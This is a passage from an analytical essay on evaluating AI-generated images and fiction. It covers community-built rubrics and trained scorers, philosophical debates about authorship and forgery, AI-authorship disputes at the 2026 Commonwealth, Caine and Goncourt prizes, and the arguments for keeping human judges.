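Much larger studies are possible if raters answer fixed questions. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 pictures from people in ten countries. They took descriptions of customs from an educational website, had GPT-4o turn them into prompts, and kept the 983 prompts that most local reviewers accepted. Four image generators produced the pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

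Raters considered both what a prompt stated and what it implied. For example, one prompt was for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. The couple is an explicit expectation, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit ones that the prompt did not mention but someone familiar with Hindu weddings would look for.

Raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. In 68% of those cases they reported that the picture failed to meet an explicit expectation, and in 49% an implicit one (some reported both). About 22% of all ratings therefore mentioned an unmet implicit expectation. Not all of these failures were serious, because raters also had to give less than full marks to pictures they found partly satisfactory.

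These raters flagged only 10% to 16% of each generator's pictures as stereotypical, far below the 75% in the study by Kiden and colleagues. The studies used different prompts, generators and raters, but how people viewed the pictures may also have mattered. The groups in Kiden and colleagues' study saw three pictures for each prompt and discussed them. Nayak and colleagues generated one picture per prompt from each generator, which they acknowledge made stereotypes harder to identify.

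They then tested whether automatic metrics gave similar ratings. The best metric's scores correlated at 0.31 with people's ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, compared with 0.38 between people. The small gap between these figures makes the metric look better than it is, because a perfect metric would score much higher than 0.38. If 0.38 is the correlation between two individual raters, the formula for a judge's ceiling gives √0.38, or about 0.62, against one rater and about 0.80 against the average of three.

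The metrics' explanations were also poor. VIEScore, a method in which GPT-4o scores a picture and explains the score, had a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well its explanations matched people's complaints about the same pictures, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. Giving GPT-4o the instructions written for human raters raised this only to 2.37, and the correlation to 0.32.

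A language model may still contain more information about a custom than it uses when scoring. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash add unstated details, such as typical objects and family roles, to 200 prompts that had produced poor pictures. The average VIEScore of the new pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. VIEScore agreed poorly with people, so this is weak evidence that people would have preferred the new pictures. But it suggests that written instructions could supply some of what the prompts left out.

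### Writing a community's knowledge down

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine could apply such instructions. The researchers worked with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, two states in southern India. Each group discussed two objects important to its culture. The British group discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille.

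In hour-long online workshops, participants judged whether a picture could represent the object to the general public, and explained why. For blind participants, the researchers described each picture. They then turned participants' explanations into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture passed only if it met every criterion. For example, a guide cane had to be long, straight and partly white, with a tip at the bottom, and it could not be a wooden walking stick.

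Participants' reasons for these seemingly simple criteria often depended on cultural meaning. Blind participants objected to pictures of blind people with walking sticks because mostly sighted people use them, so the pictures hid something distinctive about blind people's lives. Notetakers can have either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, but participants preferred pictures of braille keyboards, partly because these supported their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. Evaluators could not have learned of that preference from reference photographs alone.

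GPT-4o did much worse on some objects when it wrote rubrics without the community. Its rubric for the notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's.

When a researcher applied the community rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority verdict more than 80% of the time. That is encouraging, but the researchers had written the rubrics from discussions of the same pictures. Participants also disagreed on 33% of the pictures, so some majorities may have been small.

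Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object, and a team member and GPT-4o each applied the rubric to them. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. The last column of the table shows this agreement corrected for chance, calculated from the study's figures.

| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
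| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0 |

Agreement was high mainly because most of the pictures were bad. A judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher on all 50 boats and 92% of the notetakers, and would have matched or beaten GPT-4o on every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o's approvals were especially unreliable, since the researcher had rejected about three in four of the notetakers it approved and all of the boats it approved.

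GPT-4o did well on obvious features and badly on shape, layout and material. Its judgments matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of a boat's stern and 39% on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement of dots. Participants had called many of the misjudged features very important. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might judge shapes more accurately, but that would not help with anything the rubrics left out. These rubrics covered single objects, not scenes like the one at the press club.

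### Training a scorer on a community's ratings

A rubric can contain only what someone can put into words. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a method that learns from examples instead. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for people with visual impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. Each had already put together a library of 400 photographs showing how its members wanted others to see them.

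The researchers used descriptions from each library to generate up to 300 pictures, and one designated leader from the organisation rated each picture from 1 to 5. They had tried asking leaders to compare pairs of pictures, but the leaders found it hard to say whether a picture that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that erased the disability. Rating different aspects of a picture separately did not work well either. The researchers then trained a small language model that accepts images to predict each leader's overall rating.

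A single rating let the leaders weigh one fault against another. The leader of the organisation for people with visual impairments wanted pictures to show learners using equipment with their hands correctly placed, in a Kenyan classroom alongside sighted pupils. A picture like this could get a high rating even if the braille machine was slightly wrong, but a rubric that required every criterion to be met would reject it.

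The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same leaders rated. They compared the scorers with several existing metrics, of which LLaVAScore did best overall.

| Community | Scorer (Kendall's correlation) | LLaVAScore (Kendall's correlation) | Scorer (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
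| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Ignoring ties, the scorers put 61% to 75% of pairs in the same order as the leader. They clearly did better than the same language model without the training, whose correlations were close to zero. Their advantage over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant in any community once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. All three differences favoured the scorers, so the training probably helped, but measuring by how much would require a larger test.

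When the leader for visual impairment rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The leader's inconsistency limits how well any scorer could do, but the scorer for that community reached less than half that value.

The scorers were more useful as filters. When the researchers kept only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or more, 20% to 50% of the bad pictures got through, depending on the community, compared with at least 95% with the untrained model. The filters also kept 69% to 90% of the good pictures. The researchers had removed the most offensive pictures by hand to spare the leaders, so nobody knows how well the scorers would detect those.

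### Disagreement within a community

One objection is that a community may have no shared view for a machine to learn. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant wanted pictures of women to show the traditional clothes that most women wear, not the Western clothes that a small minority wear. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. Other participants wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles in pictures of their cities, though one of them pointed out that ambassadors would prefer a cleaner version.

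As with the harbours, offering several pictures would settle some of these disagreements. Three women in traditional clothes and one in Western clothes might satisfy both participants. Discussion can also teach people things they didn't know. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described ten days of celebrations for the spring festival of Nauroz, including contests with eggs, while another said she had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

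Disagreement about what a picture should show does not make an outsider's opinion equally good. The people who argued about clothes could still have agreed that the press club looked wrong. But keeping only the points of agreement may reproduce the dominant view. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, which left out criteria that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape.

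In the study by Qadri and colleagues, a woman from Kashmir complained that image generators add women in hijabs for the sake of diversity, although Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women as well. A rubric for "a Kashmiri woman" that kept only the majority's expectations might require a headscarf and reject the pictures she wanted. Developers could avoid this by keeping disputed features optional, or by reporting how many people accepted a picture instead of giving a single verdict.

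### Panels that speak for others

A panel's judgements can also go out of date. An Indian participant said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but she no longer sees women doing so even in Punjabi villages. A rater using a rubric from her grandmother's time would mark a picture of bareheaded women of her own generation as wrong. The leader who rated pictures again after six months had become stricter about some details, such as an implausible guide dog, so a scorer trained on the earlier ratings would learn a standard the leader had partly abandoned. The remedy is to repeat the work every few years, which makes it more expensive.

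It is harder to answer the objection that most members of a community never chose the people who speak for it. The leader of the Kenyan organisation for visual impairment, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop with 16 people and then consulted more than 50 others over three months. This gives the leader a much better claim to speak for the learners than a researcher or an anonymous rater has. But many blind people in Kenya are not learners in its schools and colleges, and they may want something different.

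Somebody has to set the standard, and without a panel it would usually be the developer. That is a good reason to prefer a panel for testing what a generator does by default, but a weaker reason to let the panel's scorer block pictures that people specifically request. For example, a blind photographer might want an unflattering picture of a bored pupil in a segregated classroom. A scorer trained to favour confident learners in inclusive classrooms could reject it, which would restrict a member of the community the panel was meant to help.

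Some people may not want their culture to appear at all. Participants in workshops held by Kiden and colleagues suggested that a generator should decline to depict a small community that has refused permission. They also feared that companies would collect cultural knowledge and communities would lose control of it. Whether communities have a right to decide these things is a separate question from whether they judge pictures more accurately.

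### Saving people's time

This work takes a lot of time. The disability organisations committed to three or four months of research and received financial support. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India. They warn that taking part may not lead to better pictures in any product, so payment may be the only benefit participants can count on. Repeating even a one-hour workshop for thousands of communities and objects would be impractical.

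Johnson and colleagues suggest having a language model draft a rubric and asking a few members of the community to check it. If the draft is nearly right, as it was for the Kasavu saree, they could correct it quickly. If the draft requires a visual display on a device for blind people, the researchers would know they need a proper workshop.

Thin measures can also save time by catching plain errors. In CulturalFrames, about two-thirds of the ratings below full marks involved something the prompt explicitly stated. Software could remove many of these pictures before anyone from the community reviews them, if its developers have tested it on the relevant features. For example, GPT-4o could be trusted to reject a picture of a cane with no white on it, but not a picture of a boat with the wrong stern.

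The remaining pictures would still need evaluators who know the culture, perhaps more so as generators improve. In CulturalFrames, the weaker generators made explicit errors most often, but GPT-Image, which made the fewest errors overall, made about as many implicit errors as explicit ones. A generator that drew every boat and building correctly could still make an implicit error, such as showing people boating at a gurdwara.

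## Authorship and what a jury can judge

A person from Kerala can judge whether a picture shows a proper Kasavu saree without knowing whether a camera or an image generator produced it. But learning that it came from a generator might change her opinion of the picture. Philosophers have long argued about whether facts about a work's maker should affect its value, mostly using forgeries as examples.

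### A perfect forgery

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced that he had found a masterpiece by Vermeer, a *Supper at Emmaus*. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter, confessed in 1945 that he had painted it himself. Few people would now mistake it for a Vermeer, so a critic can say that Bredius simply overrated it. A forgery that nobody could tell from an original by looking is a harder case.

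The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that even a perfect forgery has something wrong with it as art. He thought every work of art is partly a performance, in which somebody solves problems with the means available. In one of his examples, a listener thrilled by a pianist's speed on a recording would admire the playing less on learning that an engineer had sped up the tape, although the sound would be the same. A forger similarly misrepresents what he has achieved. Vermeer had to work out how to paint light falling across a room, whereas a forger can study Vermeer's solution.

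The opposing view is that only the text or image counts. William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. In 1965 the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued similarly that if van Meegeren's canvas was beautiful when people took it for a Vermeer, it was just as beautiful after he confessed, and its fault was a lack of originality.

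Hamilton's distinction between aesthetic and artistic verdicts reduces the apparent conflict between these views, because a perfect forgery can be as beautiful as the original and still be a smaller achievement. Walton's theory of categories raises a more serious problem for the view that only the text counts. If a flat sentence in a novel is the author's parody of flat sentences, a reader who doesn't know this will misjudge the sentence itself.

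Dutton died in 2010, before modern image generators existed, but it is fairly clear how his account would apply to them. A generated picture in Vermeer's style could reflect real achievements by the engineers, the painters whose work trained the system, and the person who wrote the prompt. But a viewer who admired it as a display of skill with a brush would be mistaken, because nobody painted it.

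### Ted Chiang's argument from choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also thinks the value of art lies in how people make it. In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, he argued that art results from making a great many choices. A 10,000-word story requires about 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the program has to fill in the rest. He thought it could do this by averaging other writers' choices, which would make the story bland, or by imitating a particular writer, which would make it derivative.

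Chiang did not rule out making art with a generator. He mentioned the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and exhibited 20 of them. He complained that companies sell these programs by promising good results for very little effort.

Miller's exhibition also shows how hard choices are to count. He kept about one picture in 5,000, which amounts to 5,000 choices for each picture kept if he judged every picture separately. But about 12 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one picture among 5,000, because each answer can halve the number left. Chiang's argument doesn't settle which count is right. The number of choices also doesn't measure quality, since a haiku may contain fewer good choices than a bad novel.

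Chiang's prediction about blandness also looks wrong for short passages. In the contest between writers and models, expert readers preferred the excerpts from fine-tuned models, though those excerpts imitated known authors, which does fit his other description. His point about communication remains. He holds that using language requires an intention to say something, and that a familiar thought can be worth hearing because a particular person means it. A jury reading an anonymous story can't check whether anyone meant it.

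### Quality and origin in the Lovelace Test

Margaret Boden proposed in 2010 that a program could pass an artistic version of the Turing Test by producing work that people could not distinguish from a human's, or that they valued as highly. These are separate abilities that require separate questions. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked both questions of 46 Polish master's students of cognitive or computer science. The title refers to Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician who doubted that machines could originate anything.

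To measure quality, the students rated four pictures from 1 ("I do not like this image at all") to 5 ("I like this image very much"). Gajewska reports an average of 3.3 for the two AI pictures and 3.2 for the two human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratings of the individual pictures do not match these averages. The AI pictures scored 3.9 and 3.0, which average 3.45, and the human ones scored 2.7 and 3.4, which average 3.05. The real gap may therefore have been nearer 0.4 points than 0.1.

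With only two pictures of each kind, the result depends heavily on which ones Gajewska chose. The students rated an AI picture clearly higher than a 17th-century painting of an archduchess's salon, and they rated a human digital artist's picture higher than DALL-E 2's dinosaur party. The scale also measured how much the students liked a picture rather than how good it is.

Gajewska showed the students five pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. They were right 75% of the time. When she showed them three other pictures one at a time, they were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. One of the pairs included Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, which many of them had presumably seen before, and without that pair they were right about 71% of the time. The single pictures may also have been harder. Still, the students explained many of their choices by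 comparing the two pictures, and a jury reading a competition entry has no human version of the same story to compare it with.

### People think a human made what they love

People's answers to Boden's two separate questions are linked. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed a 2024 online test in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten saw 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. More than 11,000 people guessed which ones a human had made, and they were right about 61% of the time. Most then named a favourite.

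People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The difference was still about 22 percentage points after the researchers allowed for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human", and it was positive for all 50 pictures. The table shows how often people judged their favourites human-made.

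| | Human-made pictures | AI-made pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose the picture as their favourite | 87% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 65% | 46% |

The gap between the columns is 19 points in both rows, so people who loved a picture were about as good as others at telling AI pictures from human ones. But they were much more likely to answer "human" for both kinds. AI pictures were slightly more common among favourites (56%) than among the other pictures (52%).

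Neither expertise nor a dislike of AI art removed this tendency. People who described art as their job or greatest passion were more accurate, at 67%, but still favoured the pictures they liked best by about 23 points. Among people who rated AI art lowest, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of these believed a human had made it.

People may take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a person made it, or they may enjoy it more because they already believe a person did. The test can't separate these explanations, especially as people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. The pictures were also hard cases, chosen to have no obvious defects, and the participants were readers of one blog.

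Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that the reader thought the poem was human. This misled readers, because they rated the AI poems higher on average, at 5.30 compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

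### How a label changes the rating

Kant described an innkeeper who had no nightingale to entertain his guests, so he hid a boy in the bushes to imitate one. Kant wrote that once the guests learned of the trick, nobody would listen for long to the song they had found so charming.

Labels saying that AI made a work have a similar effect. Other participants in the poetry experiment were told, correctly or not, that the poems were by named poets or by an AI program. Those who believed the poems were by poets rated the same poems 0.81 points higher. Part of this difference may be due to the reputations of poets such as Emily Dickinson, not just to human authorship. In earlier studies that Chen and colleagues review, an AI label lowered ratings of paintings for liking, beauty and profundity. People also lowered the rating they had already given an image after learning that it was AI-made.

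Someone who thinks that only the text counts would call the 0.81-point drop pure bias. Dutton could defend part of it, because a reader who learns that no poet struggled with a poem has learned something about the achievement. But his argument doesn't explain why a painting should look less beautiful. People could take the question "How good is this poem?" to be about the achievement or the text itself, so the drop in that rating doesn't show which judgment they revised.

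The label effect was also smaller than the AI poems' lead among readers who didn't know who wrote them. If the two effects add, an AI poem correctly labeled as AI-written would still score about 0.3 points above a famous poet's. The poets included Chaucer and T. S. Eliot, who are difficult for most readers, so a comparison with easier human poems might give a different result.

### Inherited standards

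Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, question how confidently people dismiss AI work. They argue that art history, criticism and museums developed people's way of interpreting art over time to serve social purposes, and that it is not a natural ability. Museum visitors learned from them to read a work both as evidence of the circumstances in which it was made, as when a historian infers Dutch wealth from a still life, and as a timeless expression of what it is to be human.

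Hullman and colleagues' main example is Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In a 2023 magazine article, he discussed an explanation of why he wrote the book that GPT-4 had produced in his voice. He objected that the explanation was false, left out his actual reasons, and used vague, inauthentic language. When he objects to its accuracy, he treats the text as a report from a particular life, but when he calls it inauthentic, he compares it with an ideal of human expression. Hullman and colleagues warn that there is no point in analysing AI work if critics simply assume it lacks whatever they are looking for.

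A standard can have a history and still be a good one, so this does not show that Hofstadter was wrong. A critic can also read a work in both ways without being inconsistent, since a still life can reveal how rich the Dutch were and also move people who don't care about that. But it is inconsistent to switch standards to protect a verdict. Someone who calls a paragraph empty because no life lies behind it, and then calls it profound on learning that a person wrote it, was not judging the paragraph. A critic can guard against this by saying what is wrong with the writing before finding out who or what wrote it.

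### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter, and its judges do not know the writers' names. In 2026 it received 7,806 entries. Readers and then a panel of five judges cut these to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). The British literary magazine *Granta* published the five winning stories on 12 May.

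The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old writer from Trinidad. One judge, Sharma Taylor, called his language "sublime - precise yet richly evocative", as quoted in ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026).

Soon after publication, some readers said the story's sentences sounded like ChatGPT's. The detection program Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated and flagged two other winning stories, one only in part. Nazir denied using AI. He said that a chronic health condition makes long periods at a desk difficult, so he dictates nearly everything into his phone and then edits it lightly (The Indian Express, *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'*, 2026).

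The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' word. Its director-general explained in May that it did not run unpublished stories through AI checkers because of concerns about consent and ownership, and that it had to operate on trust until a reliable method existed (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). The Foundation then held a review in which it interviewed all five winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June it said it was satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

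*Granta* had by then decided to stop publishing the prize's winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, an unreliable way to establish who wrote something. The Indian Express reports that Claude's assessment was that the story was AI-written. ABP Live reports that Rausing called *Granta*'s own testing inconclusive and said that perhaps nobody would ever know. On 30 June the judges named Nazir the overall winner. Their chair, the novelist Louise Doughty, called his story original and "deeply moving", according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

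### What the detector can show

Pangram's makers say that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 7,806 human-written entries on average. If the true rate for such stories were one in 100, it would flag about 78, and the organisers would have to investigate many innocent writers.

One test gives only weak support for the lower rate. A Pangram scientist checked 75 regional winners, five for each year since 2012, and the program flagged none of the 65 from before 2025. Even with an error rate of one in 100, there would be about a 52% chance (0.99^65) of no false alarms among those 65 stories.

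The error rate may also vary between groups of writers. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, who are probably common among Commonwealth entrants. The Stanford article Kejera links to covers non-native English writers and older detectors, so it doesn't show that Pangram has this bias. But an error rate averaged over all creative writing wouldn't rule the bias out. A clean result doesn't prove human authorship either, since Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models in the writing contest.

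Drafts and interviews are better evidence than a detector's score because they concern how the writer worked. A writer can usually explain why they moved a scene or cut a character between drafts. Drafts can be fabricated, but faking a dated series and discussing it convincingly is harder. The Foundation's statement lists the kinds of evidence it examined but doesn't describe what the evidence contained, so outsiders have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

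### Which question the jury answered

The judges were asked which anonymous stories were best, and the question of who or what had written them came up only later. If the Foundation's finding is right, the judges chose a story by a human writer, and some readers and a program mistook it for AI writing. If the Foundation had instead found that AI wrote the story, that would have shown that judges who were not looking for AI failed to notice it, but not that they were wrong about the prose.

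Some readers thought the prose was bad, and they may be right, but that criticism is about quality and would apply to the same sentences whoever wrote them. Many people also read the story only after hearing the accusation, much like participants who see an AI label, so their low opinion of it is weaker evidence than it would have been before the accusation.

The judges had the opposite problem, because a jury picks the work it likes best, and people tend to think that a human made what they like best. Organisers therefore choose a bad time if they ask judges about a story's origin just after the judges have come to love it.

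### The Caine Prize

A similar allegation followed the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, when an article in *The Atlantic* in October said that the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, might have been written with AI. The organisers' review, announced on 11 November on The Caine Prize's *Press* page, found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the award stands. The organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also analysed the data attached to the author's four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing.

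A finding of "no evidence" is slightly weaker than the Commonwealth Foundation's finding that AI was not used. Both reviews covered only the origin of the work. From 2027, the Caine Prize will ask publishers and shortlisted writers for declarations about AI and will give judges guidance on raising concerns.

### The Goncourt and ten hidden words

The Goncourt Academy, which awards France's best-known literary prize, made human authorship an explicit condition of its approval. In September 2026 it removed *C'était ça ou mourir*, a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, from its list of 16 candidates. The book had already sold more than 35,000 copies and won another prize. The academy said AI had very probably produced a significant part of the book, according to UNN's *Goncourt Prize winner admits using AI in novel* (2026). Orélien replied that no machine had written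 a single sentence. In October his Canadian publisher said new evidence showed he had used AI, and stopped working with him.

The academy wanted to honour literature by men and women, which is close to Dutton's view that a work's value includes what somebody achieved. It did not claim that the novel was worse than it had thought. Infobae's *Jaenada, premio Goncourt* (2026) reports that the academy now plans to change its rules to require that entries be written by human beings.

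The eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, shows why such a rule would need careful wording. The day after he won, he said he had used AI three times for his novel about an unsolved murder in 1940s Paris. He had asked chatbots a technical question and mocked their contradictory answers, used AI for some research, and hidden half a sentence by ChatGPT in the book as a game with his readers.

Dozens of readers sent Jaenada guesses, but nobody found the ten machine-written words, according to Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026). They are the end of a play on a French idiom, and the whole joke says roughly that believing something costs nothing but doesn't put bread on the table either. Ten words in a long novel are too few to show much about whether readers can recognise AI prose. But a strict rule against any machine-written text would disqualify the book over a joke Jaenada had planned. On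 Chiang's account, hiding the words was one of the author's choices.

Some people complained online that the academy had given its prize to one writer who used AI after excluding another. Jaenada replied, in The Standard's *France's top literary prize winner defends 'playful' use of AI* (2026), that his use was limited and that he had acknowledged it openly. Those differences affect how much of the book is his and whether he misrepresented it, which matters if the prize rewards a writer's achievement but not if it rewards only the text.

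Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, for very short fiction, accepts entries written with AI, so its judges can choose the story they like best without first establishing that a person wrote it. This suits a competition meant to find good stories. It would suit the Commonwealth prize less well, because that prize is also meant to help writers, many of them early in their careers, and giving it to a story that no person wrote would not help any writer.

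## The arguments for and against human evaluators

A literary prize can require that a person wrote the winning story without requiring that people choose it. People who favor human judges usually have one of five reasons, and these reasons do not all support the same judging arrangement. For example, a machine that judged more accurately than people would remove the reason for using human judges if that reason was their accuracy, but it would make little difference if the reason was that the work depicts them.

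### Accuracy

The argument from accuracy is that an organisation should use whichever evaluator gives the best verdicts, and that people give better verdicts than machines. The first premise is reasonable when only the result matters, as when a shop chooses photographs for a catalogue. The second is true only of some tasks. GPT-4o approved pictures of Kerala racing boats that failed the community's criteria, but for 22 out of 30 people, a program predicted their ratings of photographs better than the best of five human guessers did.

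One person can also be a poor guide to what people in general think. In the study of Persian texts by Modarres and colleagues, the reliability of one student's creativity scores was about 0.16. One student's scores would therefore be expected to correlate at about 0.40 (the square root of 0.16) with the average scores of an unlimited number of similar students. For human-written texts, the model judges' average correlation with the five students was 0.34, or about 0.49 after correcting for noise in the students' scores (0.34/0.70). A typical model judge's scores may therefore have matched the group's taste slightly better than one student's did. For AI-written texts, the corrected figure is only about 0.29, so a student would have been the better choice. These figures are rough because the reliability was calculated from both kinds of text together.

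Any advantage human evaluators have may also be temporary. Many of the failures in earlier sections involved models that companies have since replaced, so an editor who keeps human readers only for their accuracy should be willing to stop using them when a machine is more accurate.

A machine that is more accurate than people on average may still be less accurate at some kinds of work. Suppose it judges 1,000 wedding photographs and gets 50 wrong, an accuracy of 95%. If 40 of the photographs are from Aceh, it could have misjudged all 40. Someone who knew Acehnese weddings and corrected those judgments would raise the accuracy to 99%. The argument from accuracy therefore supports using people for particular kinds of work, as long as tests show that they do better.

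### Dependence on human responses

One argument for human evaluators is that people's responses may be the standard for judging beauty. A thermostat can predict when office workers will feel cold, but if it predicts that they are comfortable and they are all shivering, the prediction is wrong. If aesthetic value depends on human responses in a similar way, a machine's judgment of what is beautiful cannot be right when everyone disagrees with it, so someone has to keep asking people.

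Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, applies the engineering term "ground truth" to this problem. Ground truth is the reference data against which developers check a model, such as correct labels for the objects in a picture. Arielli points out that people's responses, the simplest candidate for ground truth in aesthetics, do not supply a single standard, since one person may find a photograph of an ocean sunset beautiful while another finds it kitsch.

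Someone who thinks beauty exists independently of human responses would reject the argument's premise. Even someone who accepts the premise can object that a sample of responses is enough. Pollsters do not interview every voter, and a developer with good ratings of 10,000 photographs may not need people to rate the next million. This objection is serious because, if it is right, people are needed to train and test a system but not to make each decision.

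The reply is that a sample only covers the kinds of work and the people in it. Conwell and colleagues' formula for the beauty of faces, for example, was almost useless for other photographs. Developers can also lose touch with the original responses by training one machine on another's verdicts. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with readers' scores, a second judge learns from the first and correlates with it at 0.9, and a third learns from the second in the same way. If each judge's new errors are unrelated to the readers' taste, the third judge's correlation with the readers is

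0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

though each developer could truthfully report 0.9. Arielli describes a similar worry about generators, which critics call "AI cannibalism": models that learn from other models' pictures and texts may gradually lose variety and quality. The argument from dependence does not require a person to approve every picture, but it does require developers to compare their judges with people, not just with other judges.

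### Changing taste

Samples also go out of date. Arielli notes that a pleasing pattern can become dull once it is predictable, and that someone who likes ornament may later prefer plain design and find the same ornament excessive. Earlier raters also could not have seen styles that appeared later. On this argument, a machine that learned from past responses will keep applying past taste, so people are needed to notice when something new is good.

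People have often failed to recognise the value of new work. The jury of the Paris Salon, France's main public exhibition, rejected Monet's *Women in the Garden* in 1867. When Monet and his friends held their own exhibition in 1874, a critic used the word "Impressionists" to mock them. Present-day raters also tend to favour familiar text, so a human jury won't necessarily be open to new work.

However, the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel was buying Impressionist paintings by the early 1870s, and other people came to like them later. A network trained only on the Salon jury's verdicts would have missed this change. A modern language model could write a good defence of loose brushwork if asked, but it could also defend many styles that nobody would ever enjoy, so human responses are still needed to show which styles are worth pursuing.

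It also matters how many independent judges there are. Suppose 20 editors each have a 10% chance of accepting a story in a strange new style. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 - 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Suppose a writer sends a story to 20 publishers, and the editor at each has an independent 10% chance of liking it. The chance that at least one accepts it is about 88%. If all 20 use the same model judge, and it has a 10% chance of liking the story, the chance that anyone accepts it is only 10%. Real editors are not fully independent, since many went to similar universities and read the same books, and using different models could provide some variety. But a model no more conservative than a typical editor could still make it much harder for new work to find a publisher.

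### A say in how one is depicted

According to the argument from standing, people have an interest in how others depict them, and this entitles them to help decide what counts as a good depiction. On this view, predicting their opinions is not enough, just as a government that could forecast every vote would still have to hold an election. The argument does not depend on people being better judges than machine learning systems.

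Qadri and colleagues argue that AI researchers and anonymous evaluators now have the power to decide how AI depicts a culture, though they often know little about the lives of its people. Hiring evaluators from the culture only partly solves this problem, because they normally have to fit their answers into categories the researchers chose. For example, many evaluations measure diversity by skin tone, which may not be the difference that matters most to a particular community. To have a real say, evaluators would therefore also need to help choose the questions.

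The claim that a community has standing to judge pictures of itself conflicts with other people's freedom to make them. A painter does not need permission from the Swiss to paint Switzerland, and there would be little satire if its targets could veto it. Standing would be a bad principle if it gave every community control over every picture of itself.

A weaker version avoids this difficulty by applying only to a generator's default output. No individual artist's vision is at stake there, and the generator may repeat the developer's choices in thousands of pictures.

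This claim would hold however much accuracy improved, but it covers relatively few judgements. Under it, nobody has special authority to judge an abstract painting or a photograph of a mountain lake, and no community has authority over pictures of another. A Pakistani participant in the workshops said that their view of Africa was already biased and would affect how they evaluated pictures of it.

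### Judging as an activity

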